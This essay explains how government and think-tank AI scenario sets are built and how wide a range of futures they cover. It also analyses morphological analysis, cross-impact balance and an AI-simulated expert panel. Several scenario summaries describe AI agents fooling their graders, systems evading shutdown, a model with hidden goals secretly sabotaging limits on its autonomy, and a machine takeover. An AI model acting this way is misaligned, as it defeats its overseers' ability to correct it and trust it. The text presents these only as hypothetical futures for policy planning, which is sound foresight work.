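# Scenario methods for eliciting expert views on future AI, and the range of futures they present

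## What scenarios and vignettes are, and how they differ from forecasts

A scenario is a description of one way the future could go, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is. The two overlap more than some scenario writers have admitted. American military planners began writing scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell began using them around 1970. Governments and think tanks now use scenarios to find out what experts believe about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), where they disagree and what they would do.

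A short example shows how the method works. It retells the opening of "Plateau", one of the scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the work of a European think tank:

In one scenario, by 2026 AI models are smarter than before but still make simple reasoning mistakes, new training data is running short, and AI agents have learnt to fool the automatic checkers that grade them. American investment stalls. By 2027 small, cheap models that run on local machines have the advantage, and Europe is benefiting from them.

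An expert can answer several separate questions about these lines. One is whether the story is plausible. An engineer might accept the data shortage but doubt that investors would lose heart so quickly. Another is how probable the story is. The probability will be low for any story with this many parts, since each added detail can only lower it. If five independent details each have an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about one in three. The expert can also say what would follow, such as half-built data centres with nobody to rent them, and what a European government should do about it. Finally, the expert can point out what the story leaves out, such as China and the armed forces.

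An expert reading these scenarios in late 2026 would also doubt the dates. In June, the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) described AI as having already transformed software development and cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with a stall in the same year. That would count against a forecast of a 2026 stall. The scenario is still useful, because a plateau could come later and planners may want to think about one, but this also makes scenarios difficult to prove wrong.

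A vignette is a short scenario, from a paragraph to a few pages, used as working material in a workshop or survey. It may be based on a longer scenario from a scenario set, which is a group of scenarios that a team builds together for people to compare. Elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing out what experts believe, in words or numbers. Foresight is the wider activity of studying possible futures in an organised way to inform present decisions.

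The literature defines "scenario" in many ways. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) collected statements of what "a scenario is" and assembled their common parts. In their synthesis, a scenario is set in the future, refers to external forces, is possible and plausible, and takes the form of a story. Most writers would add that it should be internally consistent. A scenario can meet all these criteria without being the most likely future.

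A forecast is a claim that someone can later check. Pierre Wack (1985), in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*, recalled that in the summer of 1981 five prominent forecasters gave a median prediction of 2.1 per cent growth for the American economy in 1982. It shrank by 1.8 per cent. Wack argued that forecasts are right often enough for people to trust them, but fail at major turning points, when companies most need them.

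### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", explorative scenarios "what can happen?", and normative scenarios "how can a specific target be reached?" Each category has two types, and FoAM's online guide *Scenario methods* names them.

The predictive types are forecasts and what-if scenarios. A what-if scenario fixes an assumption and works out the result. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) does this for world output, using four paths. The first follows an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade. In the second, adapted from work by the economists Korinek and Suh, full automation takes 20 years and growth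 rises from about 2 per cent a year to 18 per cent, at which output doubles roughly every four years. The third, from the bank Goldman Sachs, adds 7 per cent to world output over ten years, which is a little under 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The fourth, from the economist Acemoglu, has only a modest boost.

Explorative scenarios can be external, describing forces outside the user's control, or strategic, describing what happens if the user acts in a certain way. The four scenarios in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, in which AI innovation advances or slows, are mainly external, as are the five that the Government Office for Science wrote for British policymakers.

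A normative scenario starts from a target. Suppose a health ministry wants every AI system in its hospitals to have passed an independent safety test by 2035. The scenario's writers assume the target has been met in 2035 and work backwards, a technique called backcasting, to describe who ran the tests, when the law changed and where the testers trained. The scenario is called preserving if the existing medical regulator could manage with more staff, and transforming if the country would need a new institution and different rules for buying software.

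The predictive category is the contentious one. Börjeson and colleagues acknowledged that Herman Kahn, who began the practice, would not have counted predictions as scenarios, but they included them because many practitioners use the word that way. In *An Invitation to Foresight*, the French futurist Hugues de Jouvenel (2004) similarly criticized economists who run one model with optimistic and pessimistic inputs and present the results as alternative scenarios. He called these variants, and argued that a real alternative needs a change in the structure of the system, "another story altogether". By that standard the four growth paths are a borderline case. They come from studies with quite different pictures of automation, but as presented they differ mainly in growth rate, and a minister can't infer from a growth rate who owns the machines.

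### Kahn, Wack and the French school

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces scenario planning to Kahn and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew out of an American air force project. Kahn wrote out different sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and used them to convince the air force that many outcomes were possible. No such war had happened, so *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) recommended scenarios as artificial "case histories". Writing a scenario also forces the analyst to work through details that are easy to skip in abstract discussion, and reveals branching points, where a critical choice changes the course of events.

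Critics objected that such stories could be misleading because they were too far from reality. Kahn replied that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", and that nobody can be certain a story departs from reality when that reality has not happened yet. This reply is only partly convincing, because it could be used to defend almost any story. Kahn did accept that the criticism could be fair for a particular scenario, even if it was not fair for the method as a whole.

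Shell started with a planning system from 1965 that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Wack, then at Shell's French company, tried Kahn's approach with two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil regime. The four resulting scenarios were of little help to decision-makers. Top management also found a later set of four, for the whole Shell group, of little help.

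Wack decided that the scenarios had listed uncertainties without separating them from what was already settled, which he called "predetermined elements." For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows about it can foresee that the effects will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days after that. Wack looked for similar elements in the oil market. The team went through the exporting countries one by one and found none with both ample reserves and ample use for more revenue. Producers would therefore have good reason to hold oil back just as demand was climbing.

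In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. One family began with a disruption of oil supply in 1975. The other assumed that there would somehow be enough oil, to show managers how much would have to go right. The team called one of these the "three-miracles" scenario. The actual disruption came in the autumn of 1973, but Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had been acting on the 1972 scenarios. The team concluded that its real task was to change how managers saw the world, and that a well-made document alone would not do this.

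A retrospective in the Harvard Business Review (2013) holds that Shell-style scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. Wack's account is less tidy. Wack described the disruption family as the most likely outcome, and by 1973 the team regarded a steep price rise as certain, with only its date, its size and people's reactions left open. There was a forecast inside the scenarios, and it was probably the most valuable part. (Wack had also run the programme, and was writing twelve years after the event.)

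Wack refused to put probabilities on whole scenarios because numbers would make them look like the statistical forecasts they were supposed to replace. Later practitioners added that a team can usually agree that a story is plausible but rarely on how probable it is. Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, argued for assigning probabilities. He said that executives give more weight to scenarios they find interesting, which tend to reflect wishful thinking, and that asking for a probability makes people explain their reasoning.

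Millett's preferred method came from the Battelle research institute. Experts choose up to 24 factors and give each one two to four possible states in a target year, with a starting probability for every state. They then judge how each state would affect the chances of all the others. An algorithm uses these judgements to move every probability to 1 or 0, and the software sorts the resulting combinations by how often they occur. Millett was arguing from experience with a method he also sold, and he did not compare results with and without probabilities. He recommended using probabilities only where there is time and money, and where managers are comfortable with numbers.

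The French school, known as *la prospective*, developed separately in the late 1950s around the philosopher Gaston Berger and the writer Bertrand de Jouvenel. Berger compared the world to a car accelerating along an unknown road at night, needing headlights that reach farther and farther. *Qu'entend-on par « attitude prospective » ?*, from the Walloon foresight and statistics institute (IWEPS), summarizes Berger's 1958 essay as arguing that most decisions rest on precedent, analogy or extrapolation, which all lose their value when change speeds up. The French writers also cared more than Wack did about what people want. De Jouvenel saw the future as something people build, so he thought foresight had to examine desirable futures as well as possible ones.

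Mixing the probable with the desirable is risky. Sudlow, in *Réflexions pour 1985*, examined the 1964 French planning report of the same name and found that its blend of the "probable" and the "desirable" contained an agenda of social compliance with the planners' technical assumptions. One safeguard is to make the reasoning visible. Godet and Roubelat (1996), in *Creating the Future*, asked that scenarios be transparent, relevant, consistent and likely, though Wack would have objected to requiring likelihood.

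### Why AI draws the method

Researchers studying the future of AI have the same shortage of past cases that Kahn had. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call artificial general intelligence (AGI) unprecedented and say historical analogies are of limited value. By AGI they mean, roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The usual analogy is electricity. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software can spread faster because it uses existing networks, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

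Forecasts also depend on how their terms are defined. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The first date was thirteen years earlier than in a 2022 survey. Full automation requires firms to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them, but 69 years is a very long time for adoption, and Sarma and colleagues point out that wording alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years. A vignette partly avoids this problem because it describes what the systems do and who has them, so experts can respond to events instead of a contested term. They will still disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

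Scenarios can also deal with outcomes that depend on choices, because they can include a choice and follow it through. An official who is told that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that figure, and Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason governments have made so little use of forecasts. Scenarios have become more popular in computing research. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) counted 15 scenario papers on emerging technologies in 2024, compared with about two a year from 2015 to 2020.

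Scenario methods respond to deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. This differs from ordinary risk, which Wack's oil managers knew how to handle. They would stake $5 million or $50 million on a drilling project without knowing what was underground, because they had geological theory, similar rock structures to compare and ways to spread their bets. They had no such tools for judging the future of the oil market, and were at a loss.

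AI looks much more like the second case. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the predecessor of its 2026 set, lists as unknown the abilities, ownership and safety of future frontier models, how people and firms will use them, and the state of world politics at the time. It predicts that these unknowns will interact unpredictably. Experts also disagree about whether current approaches can produce AGI at all, so they differ over which outcomes are possible as well as how likely each one is.

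Some aspects of AI's future are less uncertain than others. Sarma and colleagues find real predictive signal in the growth of computing power, in investment, and in the regular improvement of models with scale. These trends are AI's closest equivalent to Wack's rain on the upper Ganges, and a scenario writer should have a good reason for departing from them. Where the future is harder to predict, planners can look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in every scenario they consider.

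In a typical full exercise, a team picks the factors that matter most, combines their possible states into a set of scenarios, and compares the range of futures with what others have published. Experts respond to vignettes in a workshop or write their own, and the team can also survey more people using the same vignettes and ask for probabilities. The team then has to work out how much the vignettes influenced the answers, and whose assumptions about politics and power they reflect, before it presents several futures to a decision maker and asks which policies would work across them.

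## How a set of AI scenarios is built

The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) have published detailed accounts of how they built their AI scenarios. Both used morphological analysis, in which a team lists every combination of the possible states of several factors, then removes those it judges inconsistent or implausible.

Suppose a team starts with two factors, whether firms adopt AI widely or narrowly and whether many or few people lose their jobs to it, which give four combinations. The team might rule out heavy job losses with narrow adoption, leaving three, because a firm that hardly uses AI has little reason to dismiss staff because of it. Each additional two-state factor doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten factors give 1,024. The team then has to narrow these to a handful that a minister will read.

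### The British government's first set

GO-Science built its first set of scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and rounds of review. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team began with 27 uncertainties, such as levels of investment, public sentiment and the amount of conflict in the world. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties, factors that are both very important to the outcome and very uncertain. The five were capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics.

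The team also listed changes it expected in most futures. Frontier models would keep improving, a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, and AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation. These changes form the background to all the scenarios, much as Wack's predetermined elements did at Shell.

For each critical uncertainty, the team then wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030. At the high end of capability, for example, AI systems act without human input, including in the physical world, improve themselves and set their own goals. Because this outcome combines several traits, a world with self-improving software but clumsy robots has no obvious place on the axis. GO-Science called the two-ended axes "an unrealistically binary simplification" that it needed to get down to a manageable number.

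Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every outcome of the other uncertainties, 40 pairs in all, and eliminated the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Rejecting one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, but rejections overlap, so reaching 13 could have taken as few as four rejected pairs or many more. The methodology chapter gives the totals but doesn't list the rejected pairs, so an outsider can't check the eliminations.

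Experts then voted to help pick five of the 13 scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". There are 1,287 possible sets of five. Voting is an awkward way to choose a diverse set, because diversity depends on how the scenarios differ from each other. If each expert votes for the individual stories they find most interesting, the five winners could be quite similar.

When the team wrote the full narratives, it brought back the intermediate outcomes it had earlier left out. GO-Science scored each finished scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, and 12 of the 25 scores are 2, 3 or 4. One scenario, "AI 'Wild West'", scores 3 for both capability and use. The consistency test had compared only extremes, so the team had to judge for itself whether combinations like this one were consistent.

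Two other decisions narrowed the set. The team assumed no new policy from the UK government, so that officials could test their own policies against each scenario, though GO-Science conceded that a government doing nothing until 2030 is implausible. It also left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts thought that good outcomes would need policy intervention. That omission is reasonable for a tool meant to make officials uncomfortable, but it means a department can't use the set to ask whether an expensive safety measure would still look worthwhile if things had gone well without it.

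### The 2026 revision

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, which it said used the same methodology. There are now six critical uncertainties. In response to peer reviewers' comments, the team separated labour displacement from adoption, so that how widely people use AI would not be confused with how it affects their jobs. The team also moved constraints such as scarce computing power from the ownership category to capability.

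Each of the six uncertainties now has a five-point scale, which gives 15,625 possible profiles, compared with 64 if the team had kept to two extremes. The methodology chapter reports no new elimination count or vote. But an annex pairs each scenario with its closest predecessor, and four of the five are reworked versions of scenarios from 2023. The old vote therefore probably still has a large influence on which futures British officials consider.

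The annex also shows that the original consistency checks let through a combination the team later revised. "AI Disrupts the Workforce", one of the five winners in 2023, combined widespread automation with a score of only 3 for use. The team gave its successor a 5 because they decided that many firms would need to adopt AI before it could displace workers on that scale, which is the same objection as in the two-factor example above.

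Small differences in score should carry little weight. Access in the "Slow Burn" scenario, for example, is scored 2 in the annex but 3 in the narrative. The scale has also moved, because the Government Office for Science defines scores relative to the present. A 1 for capability in the 2026 set still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

Consistency is hard to judge because morphological analysis needs a yes or no for each pair of outcomes, while much of the evidence shows only what is usually true. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder for authorities to monitor and easier for bad actors to strip of safeguards, but they are also easier for outside researchers to check for faults. Rivalry between countries could speed up AI development, but alarming capabilities could push those countries to cooperate. The team generally assumed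 that more capable AI would be more widely adopted, while acknowledging that legal and organisational barriers could keep adoption low even if capability is high.

The 2026 set still assumes no UK policy and gives no probabilities. The biggest change is a new scenario, "Augmented Growth", in which people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and allied countries agree on safety standards. The team added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and merged one of the bleaker 2023 scenarios into another to make room. The team had deliberately left favourable futures out of the 2023 set, and the list of combinations didn't determine either choice.

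### Nine yes-or-no parameters

CFG built its set between August 2024 and April 2025, and published far more of its working. It started with 25 parameters that could each change a major decision, such as where to direct billions in AI investment. It then kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another, leaving out those that were too far upstream (mainly causes of the others) or downstream (mainly effects). The nine parameters ask whether:

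- AI agents can reliably do routine office tasks;
- AI can speed up AI research and development at least threefold;
- safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse;
- anyone has a dependable way to keep very capable systems to their developers' goals, which CFG calls scalable alignment;
- the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one;
- one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors;
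- the public can download the weights of a very powerful model;
- the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to outpace each other;
- at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on AI development.

CFG did not give job losses an axis because it treated them as a consequence, largely of how autonomous AI systems become. The British team did give them one. Both choices are defensible, but an expert who cares mostly about employment will find much more to respond to in the British set.

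A parameter that the team has dropped can also reappear in a scenario. CFG classed a Chinese move against Taiwan as upstream and dropped it, but one of the published endings includes an invasion of Taiwan.

Yes-or-no parameters with numerical thresholds are easier to check than the broad British axes, but cases that get the same answer can differ greatly. AI that speeds up research 2.9 times counts the same as AI that doesn't speed it up at all. The misuse parameter covers both an attack that kills more than a million people and political persuasion that shifts an election result by more than 3 per cent, which would call for very different policies.

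### What the discard rules remove

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. If a team uses a single argument to rule out one pair of states, it removes every combination that contains both. The other seven parameters can vary freely, so there are 2⁷, or 128, of these, a quarter of the total.

CFG discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, working with pairs and triplets of parameters. It lists four rules. In words, and with the arithmetic added, they are:

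| What the rule leaves out | Combinations removed if applied alone | Combinations left, applying the rules in this order |
|---|---|---|
| Separate versions for solved and unsolved alignment, where AI cannot automate AI research | 128 | 384 |
| A US–China AI arms race without automated AI research | 128 | 320 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | 128 | 240 |
| One clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China, without an international agreement | 64 | 210 |

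The alignment rule reflects CFG's reasoning that if AI can't automate AI research, systems are less likely to become highly capable and independent, so it matters less whether alignment is solved. Taken literally, the shorthand beside the rule goes further and excludes slow-progress worlds where alignment is unsolved, leaving only those where it is solved. The written explanation makes more sense, though even a slow world could have some alignment problems. In the British "Slow Burn" scenario, AI agents still surprise their operators by deleting emails and documents.

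The arms-race rule is a claim about how governments behave. CFG thought AI would be unlikely to become a national security priority without the exponential gains that automated research could bring. A historian might disagree, since Britain and Germany had a naval arms race before 1914 over battleships, which offered no such gains. Governments could also well start an AI race because they expect exponential gains, years before anyone achieves them.

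The open-weight rule is the most questionable of the four. CFG accepted that open-weight models could become about as capable as closed ones without large-scale misuse following. It left this combination out because misuse is more relevant to policy and because it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, "not because it is unlikely". In the finished set, though, the omission looks just like a judgement that such a world couldn't happen. It also tends to make restrictions on open-weight models look better than they should when policies are tested across the set, because any benefits lost through restriction would be largest in the world that CFG removed.

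The shorthand for the open-weight rule is also the opposite of the explanation. It excludes open-weight models with inadequate safeguards, which is the misuse case that CFG wanted to keep. The safeguards parameter covers closed models and biological design tools as well, and none of the nine parameters directly measures whether people misuse open-weight models.

The front-runner rule follows logically only if the front-runner is American. If an American developer is a year ahead of everyone, America can't be less than a year ahead of China. (CFG's explanation describes a narrow lead as at least a year, apparently by mistake, since the parameter table lists it as less than a year.) If a Chinese developer were a year ahead, there would be no American lead to measure, and the nine parameters have no clear place for that possibility.

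CFG acknowledged that people disagree about what is plausible and relevant, and said it had tried to challenge its own assumptions through structured internal discussion. It also published its rules, so outsiders can find problems like these, which they can't do with the 19 combinations the British team eliminated.

### From combinations to stories

The four rules leave 210 combinations. To reduce these to about ten, CFG stopped working from individual parameters and asked which broad situations a policymaker most needed to see. One was escalating competition between the US and China. The team defined a typical case, with automated AI research, a marginal American lead and no treaty, and asked whether changing the other parameters would alter the decisions that governments face. If not, the team merged the variations into other scenarios. CFG accepted that this lost some nuance.

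It also wrote that it hadn't targeted a fixed number of scenarios, though it expected about ten from the start and set ten as a maximum so that readers wouldn't be overwhelmed. That limit is sensible, but it doesn't indicate how many distinct futures there are.

CFG drafted its stories year by year, and some of them share an opening and diverge after an event. The British narratives mostly describe conditions in 2030, one uncertainty at a time, with some notes on what might follow by 2040. Experts can comment on the timing and order of events in a year-by-year story, and on whether the parts of a description of 2030 fit together.

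Some 20 outside experts then commented on CFG's drafts. The team recruited them from universities, civil society and government and left out people with direct industry affiliations, whereas GO-Science had included industry. In the first draft, the arms race led to open conflict. Some experts suggested that rival states might instead settle into a long stand-off, and CFG kept both endings. It also changed an ending of its fastest scenario after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models. CFG eventually published five scenarios with two endings each, which it says had moved on from the ten narratives the combinations produced.

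CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it. Its last step was to estimate how the largest AI training run would grow, using rates chosen to match the stories. It assumed initial growth of 2.5 times a year in the "Plateau" scenario and 3.5 times in "Take-off", slowing in later years. The resulting graphs make the scenarios easier to compare, but they are not evidence that any of the stories is realistic.

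### Two axes and four boxes

A simpler technique is to choose two critical uncertainties, cross them to make four boxes, and write a story for each box. Wack's first French scenarios had this form. People can remember four stories, and workshop participants can write them in an afternoon.

The difficulty is choosing the axes. Five critical uncertainties offer ten possible pairs, and six offer 15. If the British team had chosen capability and access in 2023, two of its finished scenarios, "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", would have been in the same box, since both have highly capable AI controlled by a few companies. Yet the first is about automation and a public backlash, while the second is about society coming to depend on a system too general for anyone to evaluate fully. The team would have had to drop one or blend the two.

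The axes also need to be fairly independent. If capable AI nearly always means wide adoption, two of the four boxes in a matrix of capability against adoption are hard to believe. The writer also has to decide, usually by intuition, how factors outside the matrix turn out in each box, such as how safe AI is and how well countries cooperate. CFG chose morphological analysis because it wanted to handle more than two dimensions.

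### Cross-impact balance

Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, argues that intuition is inadequate for the task. Ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another, and typically about half of them matter, so a person would have to weigh some 45 relationships at once. The psychologist George Miller put the limit of reliable human judgement at about seven interacting elements, and later research suggests the limit is even lower. If each factor has three possible states, there are about 59,000 combinations. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, although Weimer-Jehle has an interest in the conclusion, having developed cross-impact balance in 2001 for a study of European electricity markets.

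In cross-impact balance, experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or restricts each state of another, instead of banning combinations directly. Scores usually range from −3 (strongly restricts) to +3 (strongly promotes). For every combination, a computer then adds up the scores each state receives from the chosen states of all the other factors. This sum is the state's support. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the chosen state has at least as much support as any alternative.

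Here is a small invented example with three factors. Each row shows the influence of one state on the states in the columns.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Intense rivalry | Mild rivalry | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | – | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Slow progress | – | – | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Intense rivalry | +2 | −2 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| Mild rivalry | −1 | +1 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
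| Open weights | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | – | – |
| Closed weights | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | – | – |

A scenario with fast progress, intense rivalry and open weights is inconsistent, because fast progress and intense rivalry together give more support to closed weights. Open weights receive −1 from fast progress and −2 from intense rivalry, a total of −3, while closed weights receive +1 and +2, a total of +3.

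With closed weights instead of open, the scenario is consistent because every chosen state scores higher than its alternative. Closed weights score +3. Intense rivalry receives +2 from fast progress and +1 from closed weights, for a total of +3, against −3 for mild rivalry. Fast progress receives +2 from intense rivalry and nothing from closed weights, for a total of +2, against −2 for slow progress. Of the eight possible combinations, the only other consistent one is slow progress, mild rivalry and open weights.

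The result depends heavily on individual scores. Suppose another expert thinks that fast progress strongly favours open weights, perhaps because success attracts many developers who want to undercut the leaders. That expert scores fast progress as +3 for open weights and −3 for closed. In a world of fast progress and intense rivalry, open weights now total +1 and closed weights total −1. The scenario with open weights, which failed before, is now consistent, and the one with closed weights fails.

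*Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) collected researchers' experience with the method in energy studies. The method's main attraction is that the computer checks the whole space. In the few case studies that compared it with expert discussion, it regularly found futures that the discussion had missed. The score table also records what the experts believed about each relationship, so others can dispute those beliefs and rerun the analysis. For learning where experts disagree, the table may well be more useful than the scenarios.

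The method takes a lot of work, however: CFG's nine yes-or-no parameters would need 288 scores, and the six British uncertainties with five states each would need 750. It also scores factors in pairs, so it is hard to include a case where a third factor changes how two others interact. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues relay a warning that the worldviews of the people who fill in the table influence the results, and that the formal procedure can hide this. A score agreed by a group may just be the view of the majority or of its most powerful members.

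The method does not always produce a short list. One German energy study in their sample used 1,725 storylines for statistical analysis, and someone still had to choose the four that it described in detail.

### A language model as the expert panel

Filling in hundreds of scores is tedious, and a recent paper proposes using AI to do it. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one language model play five experts discussing Germany's energy transition, with specialisms ranging from regulation to public behaviour. They instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required them to reach one agreed answer on each item.

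The simulated panel settled on 15 factors with three states each, which gives over 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. It rated its confidence in each score. The computer then ran the analysis 10,000 times to see how the factors might develop up to 2050, varying the scores slightly each time, and more where confidence was low. A second simulated panel of ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and households, chose one pathway, and a third panel of three turned it into numbers for energy models.

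Ross and Ross expect this to take days instead of months. They kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the reasoning behind any score, which few human workshops allow. Rerunning the analysis with slightly different scores is also a good way to handle the problem in the small example above, and a human panel could do the same.

But this was a demonstration, and it did not compare the model's answers with those of human experts to the same questions. One model wrote all the parts, so agreement between five simulated experts is much weaker evidence than agreement between five people who trained separately. The researchers also set up the selection stage to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and it chose one. They caution that a scenario can pass the scoring test and still not make a coherent story.

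A more basic problem is that a simulated panel can't reveal what real experts think. Organisers could still use one to draft a list of factors, or a first set of scores for people to correct. If the subject were the future of AI, they would also have to consider that the model's developer has a commercial interest in the answers.

### Where judgement decides the result

Calculation gives the number of combinations and, in cross-impact balance, finds those that fit the experts' scores. People decide the rest:

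1. Which factors to include, and which to set aside as causes or effects of the others.
2. Which trends to treat as settled, and whether to assume that a government does nothing.
3. Where to put the extremes or thresholds, and how many states to allow.
4. Which pairs of states can't occur together, or how strongly one state supports another.
5. Which possible futures to leave out because they seem less useful to policymakers.
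6. Which combinations are similar enough to merge, and how many scenarios readers can cope with.
7. Who takes part, who votes, and what they are voting for.
8. What happens in each story, including everything that the factors leave open.
9. Which objections and news events justify changing the set before publication.

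## How wide a range of futures the published sets cover

The British and European teams used the same method but produced quite different futures. The British scenarios range from AI that disappoints its investors to AI that deceives its developers. The European set adds a war over Taiwan, a global licensing treaty and a future in which machines take power. Neither team wrote a future in which AI changes little. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* rules out business as usual, arguing that wide adoption of existing systems alone could change work and culture.

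### The five British scenarios

The Government Office for Science grouped its 2026 scenarios by how far AI has progressed by 2030. Progress slows in two of them, continues in two and accelerates in one.

In both slow-progress scenarios, AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people are still better at open-ended work such as strategy and negotiation. In "Slow Burn", AI spreads at about the pace of electricity in the early twentieth century, and job losses fall mostly on junior staff. In "Open Frontier", open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones, and AI spreads at a pace closer to that of the internet. AI is cheap, and many countries depend less on American firms. But criminals can automate cyberattacks that last for weeks, and operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

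AI is equally capable in the middle two scenarios, able to automate most of what a remote worker does. In "Augmented Growth", law, social expectations and scarce computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment is stable and real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s. In "Transformation Economy", two American companies control the leading systems, British unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Economic growth falls because people without work spend less and much of the profit goes abroad.

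In "Take-Off", the leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. The most advanced system developed hidden goals during training. It controls critical systems and secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, and unemployment is above recession levels.

The headings of the narratives give these scores:

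| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can be good or bad, depending on what is being scored. A 5 for security means AI mostly behaves as intended, while a 5 for labour displacement means it replaces large numbers of workers.

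### Measuring the spread

A simple way to measure how different two scenarios are is to take the difference between their scores on each axis, ignore the sign, and add up the six results. For "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" the differences are 2, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 0, a distance of 8. The largest possible distance is 24, for two scenarios at opposite ends of every axis. The ten pairs come out as follows:

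| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Augmented Growth | – | – | 10 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | – | – | – | 8 |

"Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" are the closest pair, and "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" are the furthest apart. The average distance is 11.6. Two profiles picked at random would be 9.6 apart on average, so the team's set is more spread out than chance would make it, though not by a great deal. (Using the annex's score of 2 for access in "Slow Burn" changes four of the distances by one point and leaves the closest pair the same.)

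The measure treats all six axes as equally important, but few readers would. An employment minister might well see the closest pair as one future, since both have mass unemployment among office workers. Someone responsible for AI safety would see them as nearly opposite, because AI generally does what its operators want in one and secretly works against them in the other. If the security axis counts double, the distance between these two rises to 11, and "Slow Burn" and "Augmented Growth" become the closest pair, at 10.

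The distances also don't show which kinds of future are missing. Several combinations never appear in the British set:

- Capability of 3 or more with adoption below 4. Wherever AI is good, people use it heavily.
- Capability of 5 with security above 1. There is no future in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and stays under control.
- Capability above 1 with distribution above 3. Strong AI always belongs mainly to a few companies or governments.
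- Labour displacement of 4 or 5 with cooperation above 1. Countries never work together while AI is replacing workers on a large scale.

The Government Office for Science lists the first of these gaps among the limitations of its scenarios, and adds that lower adoption could also mean fewer job losses. The other three gaps follow from the scores, and an official could easily mistake them for findings. A reader who sees only one future with extremely capable AI, in which the AI turns on its developers, may conclude that extreme capability leads AI to do this. The set contains no evidence for that, because it has no other future with extremely capable AI to compare.

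Users can narrow the range further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it took advanced AI as given and kept only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". It reasoned that the strategic question for health and care is how the system deploys and governs advanced AI, and whether Britain captures the value. But all three scenarios score at least 4 for adoption in their original narratives, so a planner who relied on them would not see a scenario in which the country has been slow to use AI.

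### The five European scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations sorts its five scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones lead it. Each scenario has a shared opening and two endings.

| Scenario | Shared opening | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
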